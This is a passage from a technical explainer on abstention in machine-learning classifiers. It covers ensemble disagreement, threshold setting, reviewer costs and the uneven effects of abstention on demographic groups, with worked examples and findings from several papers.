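The paper also examines whether explanations are stable, using scores for how strongly each feature influenced a prediction. On German Credit, two networks trained with different seeds shared, on average, only slightly more than one of their five most influential features for the same person. Averaging the scores across an ensemble made explanations more consistent, and abstaining helped further where the ensemble abstained often.

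### A confirmed majority can still be narrow

The test checks whether the developer has trained enough models to identify the majority, but it sets no minimum size for that majority. With 10,000 models, a 51% majority passes. Another 10,000 would very probably have the same majority, so the output is reproducible even though nearly half the models disagree with it. Cooper and colleagues object that a prediction can be arbitrary even when its majority is reliably known, and pairs of models agree only slightly more often in a 61–40 vote, which the test confirms, than in an even split.

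The effect of a given α therefore depends heavily on how many models the developer can train. If 60% of possible models agree about a person, an ensemble of 20 will abstain about 87% of the time, but an ensemble of 1,000 will almost always predict. On German Credit, going from ten networks to 20 reduced the abstention rate from 29.1% to 16.5%, although the individual networks disagreed just as much. The good results in these experiments came from small ensembles, which need large majorities to pass the test. Larger ensembles would abstain less and behave more like ordinary majority voting.

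Whether this is a weakness depends on the objection. A confirmed majority is a good answer to an applicant who complains that retraining might have reversed the decision, but a much weaker one to someone who objects that many equally good models would have decided differently. A defender of the method could reply that a very large ensemble is a fixed rule, and that any rule with a cut-off will separate some people who are nearly alike.

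The test also cannot detect mistakes that the models share, as when the networks of Lockfisch and colleagues consistently misclassified some medical images. On the Adult dataset, selective ensembles of 20 models still gave the wrong label to 15% of the people for whom the test confirmed the majority vote.

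## Setting the threshold and counting the cost of lost coverage

Every abstention rule has a setting that determines how often it abstains. For a selective ensemble, this is α together with the number of models, and for a rule based on self-consistency, it is the minimum self-consistency required for a prediction. A stricter setting usually lowers the selective error but leaves more people waiting for someone else to decide.

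### The error-coverage curve

To see this trade-off, a developer sorts held-out cases with known outcomes from the most agreement among the models to the least. Working down the list, they plot the error rate so far against the share of cases covered so far. The last point on the curve is the error rate at full coverage.

The table below gives such a curve for 10,000 cases. The numbers are illustrative, but the error rates of 8% and 40% used below are close to those Cooper and colleagues found for predicted and abstained cases on Adult.

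| Agreement | Cases | Mistakes if forced to predict | Error in this band | Coverage so far | Selective error so far | Lowest possible selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 5,000 | 250 | 5% | 50% | 5.0% | 0% |
| High | 2,200 | 326 | 15% | 72% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 1,400 | 420 | 30% | 86% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
| Low | 1,400 | 700 | 50% | 100% | 17.0% | 17.0% |

The last column uses a benchmark ranking that places every correct prediction ahead of every mistake, as in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025). If the classifier is right on a share a of all cases, the selective error under this ranking is zero up to coverage a and 1 − a/c at any higher coverage c. Here a is about 0.83. Real scores fall short of the benchmark, and Rabanser and Papernot attribute the gap to noise in the outcomes, an overly limited type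 of model, a score that ranks cases in the wrong order, chance variation in a finite test set, and imperfect training or a change in the data.

Their analysis also shows that recalibration does little to improve the curve, because any adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the curve unchanged. In their experiments on photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling, a common adjustment, made the networks' probabilities more accurate but barely narrowed the gap. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because averaging changes the order of the scores.

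A curve based on votes also has few points. Ten models can split between two labels in only six ways, from 10–0 to 5–5, so there may be no threshold that gives exactly 80% coverage. A developer could reach 80% by predicting for a random selection of the cases with the same vote split at the threshold, but chance would then determine which of those cases get a prediction.

### Chow's cost rule

Chow's rule sets the threshold from stated costs. If a mistake costs 1 and an abstention costs d, the expected cost of predicting on case x is r(x), the probability that the prediction is wrong, so the system should abstain whenever r(x) exceeds d. With two labels and a probability p of the positive one, r(x) is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If d = 0.2, the system abstains when p is between 0.2 and 0.8, and if d is 0.5 or more, it never needs to abstain. If a false positive costs C01 and a false negative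 costs C10, the system abstains when C01(1 − p) and C10·p both exceed d.

In the table, an abstention cost of 0.2 means predicting on the top two bands and abstaining on the rest, which gives 72% coverage. This choice depends on the error within each band. Extending coverage to 86% would add 1,400 predictions that are wrong 30% of the time, above the 20% at which abstaining is better. A developer who looked only at selective error could miss this, because it would be 11.6%, still well below 20%.

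Many organisations cannot put a number on d. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, considered two alternatives: maximising coverage for a given selective error, and minimising selective error for a given coverage. They proved that both lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's rule, ranking cases by expected error and predicting on those below a cut-off. The score used for ranking only has to put cases in the same order as their expected error.

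Disagreement among models does not always track the chance that a prediction is wrong. When 550 of 1,000 people with identical records have the outcome, nearly all bootstrapped models predict it for that record, yet the prediction is wrong 45% of the time. For someone with a rarer record, the models might split 70–30 because they had few examples to learn from, even if the majority label has a 90% chance of being right. A disagreement rule could keep the first prediction and withhold the second. Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 withholds any prediction with more than a 20% chance of error, so it would withhold the first and keep the second.

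Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, simulated ensembles of 3 to 50 models, with reviewers able to check 10% of cases. Choosing those cases by the spread of the models' probabilities caught 13 to 65 percentage points fewer of the ensemble's mistakes than choosing them by the entropy of the average probability, which is highest when the average is 0.5. This is because models can differ widely while their average is still far from 0.5 and usually right. The shortfall grew as models were added. In the setting with the most uneven noise, it rose from 13 points with three models to 57 with 50.

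Their measure of disagreement uses probabilities rather than votes. Votes split mainly when scores lie close to the decision threshold, so if all cases had equally noisy scores, a large ensemble's vote split would rank the contested cases in nearly the same order as its average score. The simulation results are therefore a weaker objection to self-consistency than to measures of spread.

Other evidence favours disagreement. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) examines the choice of which laboratory experiments to run in a search for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase gene activity. With 20% of experiments skipped, it reports a success rate 10.7% higher when disagreement determined which ones to skip than when one model's confidence did. A developer can find out which works better for a particular system by plotting both curves on the same held-out cases.

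### Choosing a threshold on held-out data

The easiest way to set the threshold is to match it to review capacity. If reviewers can handle 14% of cases, the system abstains on the 14% where the models agree least. This requires only the models' votes, not the true outcomes, but it does not guarantee any particular error rate on the remaining cases.

A target error is harder to meet. The obvious method is to choose the highest coverage at which the observed selective error is within the target. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) and *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) both use a stricter method. Zhou and Wang found that with 200 held-out cases and a target of 5%, the obvious method's error on new synthetic data exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. The obvious method tends to select thresholds at which the held-out cases happened to contain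 few mistakes, so the error on new cases is likely to be higher.

The stricter method requires an upper confidence limit on the error, not just the observed error, to be within the target. Suppose the target is 10%, and the rule predicts on 720 of 1,000 held-out cases and gets 58 wrong, an observed selective error of 8.1%. If the developer fixed the threshold beforehand, the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) upper limit on the true error rate is about 9.9% at 95% confidence, so the rule meets the target. If the developer chose the best of 21 thresholds, the limit must account for the greater chance that a low observed error was luck. Dividing the permitted 5% risk equally among the thresholds raises the limit to about 11.3%, and the rule no longer meets the target.

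Small datasets may not be able to support a useful guarantee about a rule's error rate. Even a rule that makes no mistakes needs 59 predicted cases to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 5%. Zhou and Wang calculate that a developer who searches all 200 possible thresholds in a set of 200 cases needs 149 predictions without a mistake to show this with 90% confidence. The German Credit test set has only about 200 people, and even the selective ensembles of Black and colleagues were wrong on about a fifth of the cases they predicted.

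This caution reduces coverage. In a synthetic task where 10% of cases were errors, the obvious method covered 98% of cases at a target of 10%, while the exact limit allowed 55%. At a target of 5%, the obvious method covered 85% and the exact limit allowed less than 1%.

Gogulapati applied the exact limit to an image classifier with an overall error of 7%. The experiment used separate images to train the network, set the candidate thresholds, choose among them and test the result. With 1,000 images for choosing the threshold and a target error of 5%, a rule based on the entropy of the network's probabilities covered 85% of the test images and was wrong on 2% of those. The 2% was measured on one test set, and the method guarantees only the 5% target. With 250 images, a rule based on how far an image lay from typical members of its class could not meet the target at any threshold.

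These guarantees are harder to prove for selective error than for many other measures, because tightening the threshold can occasionally raise the error by removing mostly correct predictions. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves a limit on how sensitive the threshold-selection method is to changes in the held-out data, then uses that limit to bound selective error.

### Counting the reviewers' mistakes

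Suppose the developer in the illustrative table chooses 72% coverage. The rule then abstains on 28% of cases, with an error of 8% on the rest and 40% on the abstained cases if the classifier has to decide them. If reviewers decide them instead and are wrong on a share e of them, the total error is

0.72 × 8% + 0.28 × e.

Forcing the classifier to decide the abstained cases gives e = 40% and a total error of 17.0%, so review reduces mistakes only if reviewers are wrong on fewer than 40% of those cases. Reviewers' error rate on ordinary cases probably understates their error rate here, because the abstained cases are likely to be harder. The hours in the table are based on an assumed 15 minutes per review, so 2,800 reviews take 700 hours.

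| Reviewers' error on abstained cases | Total error | Mistakes avoided per 10,000 cases | Reviewer time per mistake avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.6% | 840 | 50 minutes |
| 20% | 11.4% | 560 | 75 minutes |
| 30% | 14.2% | 280 | 150 minutes |
| 40% | 17.0% | 0 | – |
| 50% | 19.8% | −280 | – |

Review also causes delay. If it takes two weeks, 2,800 people wait that long, including 1,680 whom the classifier would have labelled correctly at once. If the organisation has only 600 hours of reviewer time for every 10,000 cases, it can complete only 2,400 of the 2,800 reviews, and the backlog grows by 400 with every 10,000 cases.

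The average of 40% can also hide cases that are not worth reviewing. The classifier is wrong on 50% of the low-agreement band but only 30% of the moderate band. If reviewers are wrong on 35% of each band, sending them both gives a total error of 15.6%. Sending only the low-agreement band reduces the total error to 14.9% and halves the review time. But it also raises the selective error from 8.0% to 11.6%, so a developer who judged the system by selective error would send both bands, which is the worse arrangement.

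Chow's rule can account for all this if the cost of an abstention is set to the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's mistakes. A case is then worth reviewing if the classifier's chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. For example, if a mistake costs as much as ten hours of reviewer time, a 15-minute review is worthwhile when the reviewer is more than 2.5 percentage points more likely to be right than the classifier.

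### Small ensembles on medical images

Lockfisch and colleagues used five kinds of medical images to test small ensembles that abstain. For the main comparison, they trained 50 copies of each of four network designs on every dataset, changing only the random starting weights between copies. They trained further networks to test the effect of network size.

Choosing the network with the best validation score did not solve the problem, because validation scores were poor predictors of performance on the test images. On retinal scans, accuracy varied among networks by 0.2% to 0.3% on the validation set, but by 3% to 6% on the test set, which had a different mix of diagnoses.

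An image counted as unstable if even one of the 50 networks disagreed with the rest, which happened for 1.2% to 50% of images. Two randomly chosen networks disagreed much less often, as the table shows. The ranges cover the four designs.

| Dataset | Test images | Two networks disagree | Predicted by one ensemble of ten, not matched by another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 3,421 | 0.4–0.9% | 0.3–0.7% |
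| Chest X-rays | 500 | 2.7–4.0% | 1.5–2.8% |
| Abdominal CT | 8,825 | 3.7–6.7% | 2.4–4.1% |
| Retinal scans | 1,000 | 4.1–6.1% | 2.6–3.8% |
| Breast ultrasound | 156 | 7.1–10.6% | 6.3–13.0% |

Larger networks that were more accurate were also more stable. In the COMPAS results, simple logistic regression was more stable than random forests, but it was also more accurate. Lockfisch and colleagues warn that more accurate models are not always more stable. In one breast ultrasound experiment, the least accurate networks agreed with each other because they misread the same images, and adding better networks increased the measured disagreement.

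The ensembles had two, five or ten networks and predicted only when all of them agreed. An ensemble of two abstains when its networks disagree, so the third column of the table also gives the coverage it loses, from less than 1% for blood cells to about 11% for breast ultrasound. Larger ensembles lose more coverage. The loss for an ensemble of ten is between the figure in that column and the share of images that were unstable across all 50 networks, which reached 50% in the worst combination. But the ensembles were right more often on the images they did label, and five networks were enough to reduce instability substantially.

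Abstention could not remove the mistakes that all the networks shared. On chest X-rays, the ensembles became more stable but kept giving the same wrong answers to some images. In the illustrative table, the models are wrong on 5% of the cases they all agree on. The level of disagreement is the same for every unanimous case, so no disagreement threshold can bring the selective error below 5%. Reducing it further would require other information, such as better data or a confidence score that ranks the unanimous cases.

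### How thresholds fail in use

A threshold suits only the number of models the developer chose it for. If 95% of possible models agree on a case, an ensemble of ten is unanimous about 60% of the time, but one of 101 less than 1% of the time. A rule that requires unanimity becomes much stricter as the ensemble grows, while the statistical test of Black and colleagues becomes more lenient. A minimum self-consistency keeps roughly the same meaning as the number of models changes, but with only a few models, many cases will fall on the wrong side of it by chance.

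Cases near the threshold are a problem for ensembles of any size. Suppose 86% of possible models agree on a person, and the rule requires a self-consistency of 0.75, which takes 87 votes out of 101. About half of all 101-model ensembles would then give that person a prediction. The last column of the imaging table suggests how common this can be with ensembles of ten. Two unanimous ensembles would almost never give opposite labels, so nearly all the unmatched cases must be ones on which the second ensemble abstained. For some network designs, the second ensemble abstained on about one in eight of the breast ultrasound images that the first had labelled. An auditor can report how many people are close enough to the threshold that retraining could move them across it.

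Choosing the threshold on the test data used to report the result makes the reported error too low, for the reason Zhou and Wang demonstrated. Comparing several scores or ensemble sizes on those data increases the chance of a lucky result. The developer should settle the models, the score and the threshold before using the test data.

Even a properly chosen threshold can fail when the data change. Zhou and Wang tested a detector of AI-generated images on pictures from seven image generators, using four to set the threshold and the other three to test it. The target was for at most 20% of accepted images to be missed fakes. The error exceeded this target every time the test set included all three of the hardest generators, but never when it included at most one of them. The guarantee covered only the mixture of generators in the data used to set the threshold, and an average over that mixture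 can hide a group with a much higher error.

Calculating a threshold for each known group and applying the strictest one to everybody gave more protection but left little coverage. In a synthetic version of the experiment with a 10% target, this reduced the share of trials that missed the target from 27% to 1%, but coverage fell from 62% to 2%. Rabanser and Papernot found that the error-coverage curve moved further from the best possible one as they corrupted the test images more severely.

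A sudden rise in the abstention rate can be a sign that the data have changed, and an operator can see it before any outcomes are known. But models may also agree on unfamiliar cases and be wrong. To detect these errors, the operator has to keep checking true outcomes for a random sample of the predicted cases. If the models predict reoffending within two years, that means waiting two years.

### The cost of training and running many models

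Training time rises in proportion to the number of models. The small image network that Gogulapati used took about 47 minutes to train on one graphics processor, so ten would take about eight hours and 101 would take about 80. Training 101 networks for each of ten divisions into training and test data, as Cooper and colleagues did with models that train much faster, would take about 33 days. Lockfisch and colleagues cite a recommendation to train at least 200 models when using the bootstrap, and favour small ensembles trained on the full data partly because they take less time to train.

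The ensemble also has to run on every new case, so 101 models need about 101 times the computation of one. The system can save some computation by running the models one at a time and stopping once the remaining votes cannot change the result. Under the 87-vote rule, it can abstain as soon as both labels have 15 votes, which takes about 30 models when the models are evenly split. It saves much less on stable cases, since a prediction needs at least 87 votes.

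These costs recur whenever the developer retrains the ensemble. The new models will split differently on some cases, so the developer must also recheck the threshold on held-out cases that were not used to choose it.

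## Checking what abstention does to each group

Even with the same threshold for everyone, a system can abstain much more often for one group than for another. On the Adult dataset, a rule requiring a self-consistency of 0.75 would have an abstention rate about 17 percentage points higher for men than for women. Whether this helps or harms men depends on how many mistakes it spares them and who decides their cases instead.

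### Three measurements and an example

An auditor needs three figures for each group:

- the abstention rate, or the share of the group that gets no prediction
- the selective error, or the error rate on the group's predicted cases
- the whole-process error, or the error rate across the whole group after someone has decided the abstained cases.

A group's whole-process error is (1 − a)·s + a·e, where a is its abstention rate, s is its selective error, and e is the share of its abstained cases that reviewers get wrong.

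The table gives a made-up example with 1,000 people in each group.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 10% (100 people) | 30% (300 people) | 20 points |
| Selective error | 5% (45 of 900) | 10% (70 of 700) | 5 points |
| Extra mistakes if forced to predict | 35 | 110 | |
| Full-coverage error | 8.0% | 18.0% | 10 points |
| Whole-process error if reviewers are wrong on 20% | 6.5% | 13.0% | 6.5 points |
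| Whole-process error if reviewers are wrong on 45% | 9.0% | 20.5% | 11.5 points |

Abstention halves the gap in selective error, from 10 points to 5, but it can still raise group B's overall error rate. If the classifier decided every case, that rate would be 18%. If reviewers are wrong on 45% of group B's abstained cases, they make 135 mistakes where the classifier would have made 110, and the rate rises to 20.5%. An audit based on selective error alone would miss this increase. Review lowers group B's error rate only if reviewers are wrong on fewer than about 37% of its abstained cases.

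If reviewers are equally accurate for both groups, every 10-point rise in their error rate adds two points to the gap, because they decide 200 more cases from group B than from group A. Even if reviewers made no errors, review would delay decisions for 190 people in group B whom the classifier would have labelled correctly, compared with 65 in group A.

Reviewers may also make different kinds of mistakes than the classifier does. A clinical study, *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), withheld a model's predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease in cases where the model was mostly wrong. This reduced the overall harm from doctors' reliance on the model but increased false negatives. Such a change would affect a group with many abstentions more, so an auditor should report false positives and false negatives separately.

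The whole-process error is the hardest of the three to measure. If a reviewer rejects a loan applicant, nobody learns whether that person would have repaid. The lender therefore can't measure the reviewers' error rate on rejected applicants unless it approves some of them anyway, for instance at random.

### Abstention can widen gaps in accuracy

In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested how a group's accuracy changes as a classifier abstains more. They trained neural networks on five datasets and made each network abstain when its confidence was below a threshold. For tasks with two labels, they defined confidence as ½ log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network gives to its predicted label. Confidence is 0 when p is 0.5 and about 1.1 when p is 0.9.

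Each dataset contains a misleading clue, a feature that often accompanies a label without determining it. The researchers formed one group for each combination of label and clue. They defined the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy when the classifier makes a prediction for every example.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Worst group's accuracy as coverage fell |
|---|---|---|---|
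| CelebA (202,599 photos) | Is the person's hair blond? | Sex | Fell |
| Waterbirds (11,788 photos) | Waterbird or landbird? | Water or land in the background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (156,848 X-rays) | Is there fluid around the lung? | A support device, such as a chest drain | Mixed |
| CivilComments (448,000 comments) | Is the comment toxic? | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
| MultiNLI (412,349 sentence pairs) | Does one sentence follow from the other? | Negation words | Rose slowly |

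Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the networks abstained more. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell for the worst group, which was usually blond men. They made up less than 1% of the training photos, and the network was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident. On MultiNLI, cutting average coverage from 100% to 50% raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

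On the X-rays, the worst group was usually patients who had fluid around the lung but no support device. These patients matter most clinically, because their condition may be undiagnosed and untreated.

The groups in these experiments combine a trait with a true label, unlike the groups in most fairness audits. If "blond" is the positive label, the accuracy for blond men is one minus the false negative rate for men. An auditor who compared only the overall accuracy of men and women could miss the problem, since most men in the photos are not blond and the network labels them correctly.

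Jones and colleagues got similar results when they measured confidence by randomly switching off parts of the network and checking how much its answer varied. A guarantee that holds on average can also fail for one group. Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026), in *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, studied classifiers that return a set of possible labels instead of just one. With one threshold for all groups, the set contained the true label for 89% of all test images but only 51% of those in the worst group.

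### Why the direction depends on full-coverage accuracy

To explain these patterns, Jones and colleagues combine confidence and correctness in one number, the margin. A prediction's margin equals its confidence if the prediction is right, and minus its confidence if it is wrong. With a confidence threshold t, the classifier is right on cases with a margin of t or more, wrong on those with a margin of −t or less, and abstains on the cases in between. If F(m) is the share of a group's cases with a margin of at most m, the group's selective accuracy is

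A(t) = (1 − F(t)) / (1 − F(t) + F(−t)).

The table applies this formula to three imaginary groups. Their margins follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and different averages.

| Average margin | Accuracy at full coverage | Accuracy at t = 1 | Coverage at t = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

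The same threshold helps two of the groups and harms the one that starts below 50%. The gap between the two groups it helps also widens, from 24 points to 27.

Jones and colleagues consider a broad class of distributions, in which a group's margins are symmetric around their average and "left-log-concave". They prove that if the group's full-coverage accuracy is at least 50%, raising the threshold never lowers its selective accuracy, and if full-coverage accuracy is below 50%, raising the threshold never improves selective accuracy.

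A distribution is left-log-concave if the logarithm of F is concave to the left of the average. Each equal step out into the left tail then discards at least as large a proportion of the remaining cases as the step before. Normal and uniform distributions both have this property. If the average margin μ is positive, the wrong predictions kept at a threshold t start at a distance t + μ from the average, and the right ones start at a distance t − μ on the other side. The wrong predictions are farther out in the tail, so raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of them. If μ is negative, the right predictions are farther out, and raising the threshold removes a larger proportion of those instead.

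Real margins are not always symmetric. The worst groups on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device were more than 50% accurate at full coverage, but their margins were skewed towards confident mistakes. The proof does not cover such cases. Accuracy for these groups rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

A binary classifier is rarely wrong about more than half of a demographic group, but this is much more common among members of the group who share the same outcome. Cooper and colleagues' COMPAS figures imply that random forests missed roughly half of the white defendants who reoffended. Abstention could therefore lower the overall error rate for white defendants while barely lowering their false negative rate, or even raising it.

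### Comparison with a rule that ignores groups

A group can gain accuracy from abstention and still get less than its share of the benefit. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared real classifiers with a benchmark that makes the same numbers of right and wrong predictions overall. The benchmark picks each kind at random, ignoring group, from the predictions the classifier would make at full coverage. It requires the true labels, so it cannot be used in practice. On all five datasets, the real classifiers were less accurate than the benchmark on the worst group. They fell even further short of a second benchmark, named after Robin Hood, that favours the worst group as much as possible.

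At full coverage, the classifier in the two-group example would make 1,740 right predictions and 260 wrong ones. It keeps 1,485 of the right predictions and 115 of the wrong ones, so the benchmark would keep about 85% of the right predictions and 44% of the wrong ones in each group. The benchmark's selective error would be 4.3% for group A and 10.2% for group B. The real rule has a slightly lower selective error for group B, at 10.0%, but it abstains on 300 people there, compared with about 221 under the benchmark.

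Less accurate groups generally need more abstentions to match the benchmark. Jones and colleagues prove a necessary condition for groups that are more than 50% accurate at full coverage. For the worst group to match the benchmark at every threshold, its density of cases with a margin near zero, divided by the other groups' density, must be at least as large as its full-coverage error divided by theirs. In the example, group B's error is 2.25 times group A's, so it needs at least 2.25 times the density of these borderline cases. A low threshold abstains on exactly these cases, so group B's abstention rate would also start at 2.25 times group A's or more. When groups differ in accuracy, a developer should therefore not expect one common threshold to equalise both selective error and abstention.

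If the worst group's margins have the same log-concave distribution as everyone else's but shifted toward lower values, the group never beats the benchmark. The X-ray margins were close to this pattern. In these experiments, closing the accuracy gap during training largely avoided the problem.

### From one model's confidence to votes

These experiments measured the confidence of one trained network, so they did not directly test rules based on disagreement between retrained models. We can adapt the theory to those rules by using the models' vote share as the confidence. Let q be the share of models that label a case correctly. The majority is right if q is above ½, so q − ½ can serve as the margin. With many models, self-consistency is approximately ½ + 2(q − ½)², so requiring a minimum self-consistency is equivalent to requiring a minimum distance between q and ½. A minimum self-consistency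 of 0.75 requires a distance of at least about 0.35.

The proposition then applies to any group whose values of q − ½ meet its conditions, but votes often don't. Vote shares cannot go beyond unanimity, so many cases pile up at the two ends. Suppose the models are unanimously right about 30 people in a group of 100, unanimously wrong about another 30, and split on the other 40, where the majority is right about 25. The majority vote is right for 55% of the group at full coverage. After the system abstains on the split cases, it is right for only 50% of those who remain. An auditor can check for this without assuming anything about the distribution, by comparing the majority vote's error rates on the group's abstained and predicted cases. The group's selective error falls only if the rate is higher on the abstained cases.

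Voting can also put small groups at a disadvantage, because the models have less data about these groups and scores for their members vary more. For example, two people may have average scores the same distance on the correct side of the decision threshold. The first person's scores vary between models with a standard deviation equal to that distance. The second person belongs to a smaller group, and their scores have twice that standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, 84% of models label the first person correctly and 69% the second, so their self-consistencies are 0.73 and 0.57. Requiring a self-consistency of at least 0.65 would withhold only the second person's prediction, although most models label both people correctly.

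O'Neill and Costello similarly criticize abstention based on confidence, which they say has a disparate impact on small subgroups. Their method uses data from broader groups to settle such cases, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every fixed prediction. They also object that audits usually compare only broad groups. A system could have equal abstention rates for men and women, for example, but a much higher rate for older women from a small minority.

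### Tests of rules based on votes

Black and colleagues reported results by group for their selective ensembles, which abstain when a statistical test cannot confirm the majority vote. The table covers ensembles of 20 networks trained with different random seeds. As before, the selective errors come from dividing the researchers' accuracy figures by coverage.

| Group | Error of single networks | Abstention rate | Selective error |
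|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men | 19.6% | 3.0% | 18.7% |
| Adult, women | 7.7% | 1.3% | 7.1% |
| German Credit, younger | 32.3% | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| German Credit, older | 22.3% | 13.0% | 15.7% |
| Taiwanese credit, men | 18.6% | 2.8% | 17.5% |
| Taiwanese credit, women | 17.5% | 2.0% | 16.9% |

In each dataset, the group with the higher error also had the higher abstention rate. Black and colleagues found that selective ensembles changed the accuracy gaps by no more than about one percentage point, except on German Credit, where the gap between younger and older borrowers grew from 10.0 points to 14.7. Abstentions count as errors in these figures. The gap in selective error, which excludes them, was 10.5 points, close to the original 10.0. Most of the apparent harm to younger borrowers therefore comes from their higher abstention rate, and whether this harms them depends on how well someone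 else decides the withheld cases.

The German Credit test set is so small that the 7.5-point gap in abstention could easily be due to chance. For patients taking warfarin, the reported abstention rates with varied seeds were below 1% for Black, white and Asian patients alike, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 3.1%.

Rosenblatt and Witter (2024), in *FairlyUncertain*, tested selective ensembles and a rule based on self-consistency, using a method that combines many decision trees. The table gives their results for predicting income from US census data. The gap in positive predictions is the difference between two groups in the share of people the classifier labels positive. The equalised-odds gap measures how far the groups differ in true and false positive rates.

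| Rule | Coverage | Error | Gap in positive predictions | Equalised-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abstention | 100% | 22% | 18 points | 17 points |
| Random abstention | 88% | 22% | 17 points | 15 points |
| Selective ensemble | 94% | 20% | 18 points | 15 points |
| Self-consistency | 89% | 19% | 19 points | 16 points |

Both vote-based rules reduced error, but neither narrowed the gaps more than random abstention did. The differences between the rows are also small compared with the reported variation of two to five points in each gap. Across the other datasets, abstention sometimes reduced the gap in positive predictions and sometimes increased it, much as random abstention did. The benchmark set each rule's coverage to minimise a combined score of error and both gaps, which should have favoured abstention if it could narrow the gaps.

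Rosenblatt and Witter say their results seem to directly contradict one of the main claims of Cooper and colleagues. The conflict is weaker for the gap in positive predictions, since there is no particular reason why removing unstable cases would make two groups receive positive labels equally often. Cooper and colleagues conclude that groups' error rates come close to equal on most benchmark tasks once one accounts for instability, so the equalised-odds result is a more relevant challenge. But it comes from a different dataset and type of model, and it does not rule out smaller gaps elsewhere.

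Combining models can change the gaps between groups even if the system never abstains. Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles*, trained 1,000 neural networks on photographs of faces and chest X-rays and averaged the predictions of ten networks at a time. When the networks predicted whether a person was 40 or older, averaging raised accuracy by 2.2 points but widened the gap in positive prediction rates between men and women by 2.2 points. The true positive rate rose for men and stayed the same for women. In several other tasks, the gaps barely changed or shrank.

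The groups that benefited unevenly also differed in how much the networks disagreed about them. To test whether this difference explained the uneven benefits, Schweighofer and colleagues created two artificial groups from pictures of clothing. Each example in one group contained the same picture twice, while each example in the other contained two different pictures of the same type of garment. The networks disagreed more about the second group because they could rely on either picture, and averaging improved accuracy mainly for that group.

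A rule based on disagreement would also tend to abstain more on a group like this. To separate the effect of averaging from the effect of abstention, an auditor can compare a single model, the ensemble at full coverage, and the same ensemble with abstention allowed. An auditor who compared only the single model and the abstaining ensemble would attribute changes caused by averaging to abstention.

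### Who is left without a prediction

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, examined abstention rates in a system that predicts whether students will answer mathematics questions correctly. They used about 149,000 answers from 1,493 students on the learning platform Eedi and tested three kinds of neural network. Each network made 100 predictions per question, with different units randomly switched off each time, and the system abstained on the 20% of cases where these predictions varied most. They used only one training seed, so they measured variation within each trained network but not between retrained versions of it.

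Abstaining raised accuracy from about 72% by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points. The abstention rates varied much more by age than by gender.

| Students | Abstention rate across the three networks |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| All four ability quarters | 16–23% |
| Weakest quarter | 16–17% |
| School years 5–8 | 15–18% |
| School years 9–11 | 22–29% |

Mitton and colleagues argue that the difference by age most likely arises because older students get harder questions. They do not consider it a fairness violation, since no group has more abstentions than the difficulty of its questions would explain.

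Their other results give some reason for doubt. The networks were more certain about harder questions, as measured by average entropy, often because they confidently predicted a wrong answer. However, the abstention rule used a different measure. Question difficulty also explained only 0.4% to 1.5% of the variation in another measure of the networks' uncertainty, but this is weaker evidence than it appears, because a factor that explains very little about individual cases can still explain a large gap between groups. For example, if half the students had an abstention rate of 16% and the other half 25%, that difference would account for only about 1.2% of the variation in who gets a prediction.

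A better test would compare younger and older students on questions of similar difficulty. If the gap disappeared, the argument would be much stronger, though older students would still have to wait for a teacher more often. The group results also cover only abstention rates, so they do not show whether selective error differed by age or gender, or whether teachers would have judged the abstained cases better.

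*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) uses a hypothetical lender to show how a similar gap could arise. Applicants from groups that lenders have historically excluded may have short or incomplete credit records, which make predictions about them less certain. The lender would then send more of them to manual review, where they would wait longer and depend more on the judgment of individual loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues add that a model can be calibrated for applicants as a whole but not within each group. The lender would then send some people to review because the model's uncertainty estimates for their group are wrong, which the developer may be able to correct.

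*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) tested a system that passes some skin images to clinicians. The paper plots each subgroup's performance at different levels of coverage, which is more informative than an overall average. An auditor would also need to know how often each subgroup's images go to a clinician, because two subgroups can have the same performance but very different waiting times.

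A high abstention rate for a group may also be deliberate. Rabanser and Papernot warn that institutions could cite uncertainty to justify abstaining on people they would rather not serve. An auditor with access to the training data can check for this by retraining the models independently and seeing whether they really disagree more about that group.

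## Changing the rule when groups are treated unequally

Abstaining on uncertain or unstable cases rarely closes gaps between groups by itself. In one comparison by Rosenblatt and Witter, methods that never abstained did best on five of six fairness metrics. A developer who finds a gap can retrain the model, constrain the abstention rule, or change what triggers an abstention. Most published corrections use one model's confidence, so a developer has to adapt them to work with disagreement between retrained models.

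### Training the model to serve every group

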